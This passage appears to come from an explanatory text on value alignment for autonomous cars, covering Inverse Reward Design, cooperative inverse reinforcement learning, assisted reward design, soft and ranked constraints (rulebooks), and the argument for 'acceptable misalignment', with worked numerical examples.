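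Mo and colleagues fixed the weight on collision risk so that a passenger's tastes could not change it. But the other three weights start equal and always add up to 1, so learning can move weight from comfort to speed. In the extreme case, the weight on speed would triple relative to the weight on collision risk.

### Treating the written loss as evidence

With the remedies discussed so far, the machine still minimizes its loss as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so it is a good guide in those situations but may be uninformative in others.

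"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour he would value in the setting he has in mind. The probability is proportional to e^(β·V), where V is the true value of that behaviour and β reflects his skill at writing rewards.

In the Arizona car example, driving fast through a crossing saves time worth 5 points, while slowing down is worth 0. The designer has written a deduction of 1 point for every fast crossing. He may have meant exactly that, or he may have wanted to deduct 1,000 or 10,000 points per collision and written 1 because it seemed to work in Arizona, where one fast crossing in 1,000 ends in a collision. In Naples, one in 100 does. Suppose the three readings are equally likely at first, β is 1, and the designer could have written either this reward or one that made the car slow down.

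| What the designer wants to deduct | Value of driving fast in Arizona | Chance that he would write this reward | Probability given that he did | Value of driving fast in Naples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per fast crossing | 4 | 98% | 49.8% | 4 |
| 1,000 per collision | 4 | 98% | 49.8% | −5 |
| 10,000 per collision | −5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | −95 |

A car that takes the reward literally calculates that driving fast in Naples gains 4 points, so it does. A car that weighs the three readings by their probabilities calculates an expected loss of 0.8 points, so it slows down. The reward makes the third reading very unlikely, because a designer who intended it would not have let the car drive fast in Arizona. It doesn't distinguish between the first two, because they lead to the same behaviour there.

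Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world where the robot encountered lava, although its designer had considered only grass and dirt. A robot that planned cautiously around its uncertainty did substantially better than one that took the reward literally.

The method has drawbacks. The machine can only consider interpretations of its goal that someone has given it, so if none of a car's interpretations includes a penalty for collisions, the car cannot infer that one is missing. A very cautious machine may also avoid anything its designer didn't test, including a harmless shortcut. And at best, the machine learns what its designer wants, which helps with Wiener's problem of a badly worded purpose but not when a passenger disagrees with the designer.

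An assistance game can include the user. Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The user and the machine share one reward, but only the user knows what it is, so the machine can earn more of it by watching her and asking questions.

Suppose the car in Naples treats the first two readings as its only guesses about what its passenger wants, and assigns them equal probability. Slowing down is worth 0 and driving fast is worth −0.5 on average. If interrupting her to ask subtracts 1 point, asking is worth ½·4 − 1 = 1 on average, because the car then drives fast only if she wants it to. The car therefore asks. Once the first reading is more than 80% likely, asking is no longer worth the interruption, and the car drives fast without asking.

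The main objection is that the machine stops asking when it is confident, even though it may be wrong. A car that counts a passenger's silence as approval might become more than 80% confident that she approves after a few quiet trips, even if she was asleep. The machine needs a correct account of how her behaviour reflects her wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it can't learn this from behaviour alone. She may also not know what she wants the car to do at a crossing in Naples. The pedestrians, who have the most to lose, are not players in the game.

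*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same uncertainty before the machine goes on sale. A computer uses the rewards a designer has written so far to infer what he may want. It then asks him to write a reward that works in a new situation, chosen because his answer should narrow the possibilities most. It might show a designer in Arizona a crossing as dangerous as those in Naples.

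They tried this with 14 robotics experts, who wrote rewards for a simulated car merging past other vehicles and traffic cones. The resulting cars broke fewer of seven driving criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the track, when the situations were chosen this way than when they were random or the most crowded. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the current reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In others, the car narrowly missed a collision without breaking any of the seven criteria, so an automatic test would have passed it.

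All the experts came from the researchers' own institution, and the task was much simpler than real traffic. The computer can also choose only from situations that somebody has supplied, so if they all come from Arizona, it can't propose one from Naples.

### Setting limits

A designer can set fixed limits for some requirements instead of weighing them against other goals. The motion-sick passenger needs a limit on sickness, and a cyclist needs a minimum distance from the car. In their work on implementable ethics, Gerdes and Thornton treat some duties this way, as constraints that the car must satisfy before it minimises anything.

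When the car can't satisfy a strict constraint, the optimisation problem has no solution and the controller has no command to carry out. A common fix is to soften the constraint. The controllers that Zhu and colleagues tuned could exceed some limits by an amount ε, which added a penalty proportional to ε² to the loss.

How well a penalty enforces a minimum distance depends on its form. Suppose that on a busy road each metre of room for a cyclist adds 16 seconds of delay, and the minimum is 1.5 metres. If the penalty for falling short by ε metres is 100·ε² seconds, the car minimises the total of delay and penalty by falling short by 8 centimetres, even though it could easily keep the full distance. If the factor is 10 instead of 100, it falls short by 80 centimetres. For a small enough shortfall, a squared penalty is less than the time saved, so the car always falls short when doing so saves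 time. If the penalty were instead proportional to the shortfall, at more than 16 seconds per metre, the car would keep the full distance whenever it could.

Mo and colleagues use a separate supervisor that checks whether each plan would make the car collide or leave the road within the next 1.5 seconds. If a plan fails, the supervisor checks a fixed list of simple commands and, among those that pass, picks the one that changes the car's speed and direction least. If none passes, it picks the one that delays the first violation longest. The supervisor intervened 1.6% of the time during learning, and the car had no collisions.

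Delaying a violation does not necessarily reduce harm. Suppose one command leads to a high-speed collision in 1.2 seconds and another takes the car slowly onto an empty verge in 0.8 seconds. The supervisor would select the collision because it happens later, and the supervisor treats hitting another car and leaving the road the same.

A ranking of the limits would avoid this. Gerdes and Thornton sketch one in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The car must first avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then other objects, and finally obey traffic laws. A higher rule overrides a lower one whenever they conflict. Under this ranking, the car drives onto the verge.

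Andrea Censi and colleagues generalised the idea in 2019 with a method called a rulebook. Each rule has a score for how badly a trajectory breaks it, and some rules rank above others. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. The car can still compare its options when every one of them breaks a rule.

On a narrow road, for example, a car can cross the centre line to give a cyclist 1.5 metres, or stay in its lane and leave 0.9. Crossing is better if the rule about cyclists ranks above the rule about the line. The car could also wait behind the cyclist and hold up an ambulance. Crossing is better than waiting if letting ambulances through ranks above keeping to the lane. If nobody has ranked those two rules, neither crossing nor waiting ranks above the other, and the designer needs another way to choose.

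A rulebook is easier for a regulator or a buyer to inspect than a set of weights, and it can include a user's wish for comfort at the bottom of the ranking without endangering anyone. But the smallest gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on a low one. Unless the cyclist rule stops rewarding extra distance beyond 1.5 metres, the car would accept any loss on the rules below it to give the cyclist another centimetre. Somebody also has to choose the ranking, and the people in the car and on the street may want different ones.

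### Deciding which failures are acceptable

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that no remedy can match a machine to people's values completely. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone. A short list of values leaves room for interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values also change, and engineers may be unable to convey them to a machine in all their complexity. Even a machine that matches people's values very well may do something they find unacceptable. The authors argue that it is better to ask when the remaining failures are acceptable.

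They compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builders do, so the builders keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. Similarly, the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution is acceptable if it meets three conditions. It must be limited, given how severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it could affect. It must be justified to those who bear it. And people must be able to revise the judgement that it is acceptable when circumstances change, such as when hotter summers make metal slides burn children.

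The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't fully specify how. Van Lier's team proposes introducing learning robots in stages. Developers first establish what a robot can do, and experts decide where it may operate. An organisation such as a hospital or museum then tries it out under supervision. Private users get it only after this trial, within the boundaries set during it. The team has not tested this process and leaves open who would oversee it.

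Someone who favours closer matching could reply that the match need not be perfect to help. Lowering the designer's gain from three times the passenger's ideal to one and a half times removes most of her extra loss, and a slider could close most of the remaining gap. The argument that a perfect match is impossible is stronger for the paper's subject, robots that keep learning in unfamiliar places, than for a cruise control with one adjustable number.

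The three conditions also reintroduce the need to weigh harms and benefits. Someone has to decide how many bruises are as bad as a broken arm before calling a risk limited, and how much the benefit to one group counts against the harm to another before calling it justified. A defender could say that a well-matched machine that does something terrible only looks well matched because the measure averages over situations, and that it would not count as well matched if the measure gave disasters their proper weight.

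The conditions are still needed despite these replies. van Lier and colleagues want engineers to first reduce the risk as far as reasonably possible, which includes matching people's values better. They then ask who bears the remaining risk. Adaptive cruise control that sets off traffic jams may perfectly suit the driver who bought it, but matching it more closely to her wishes would not help the people queuing behind her, who are delayed without having agreed to it.
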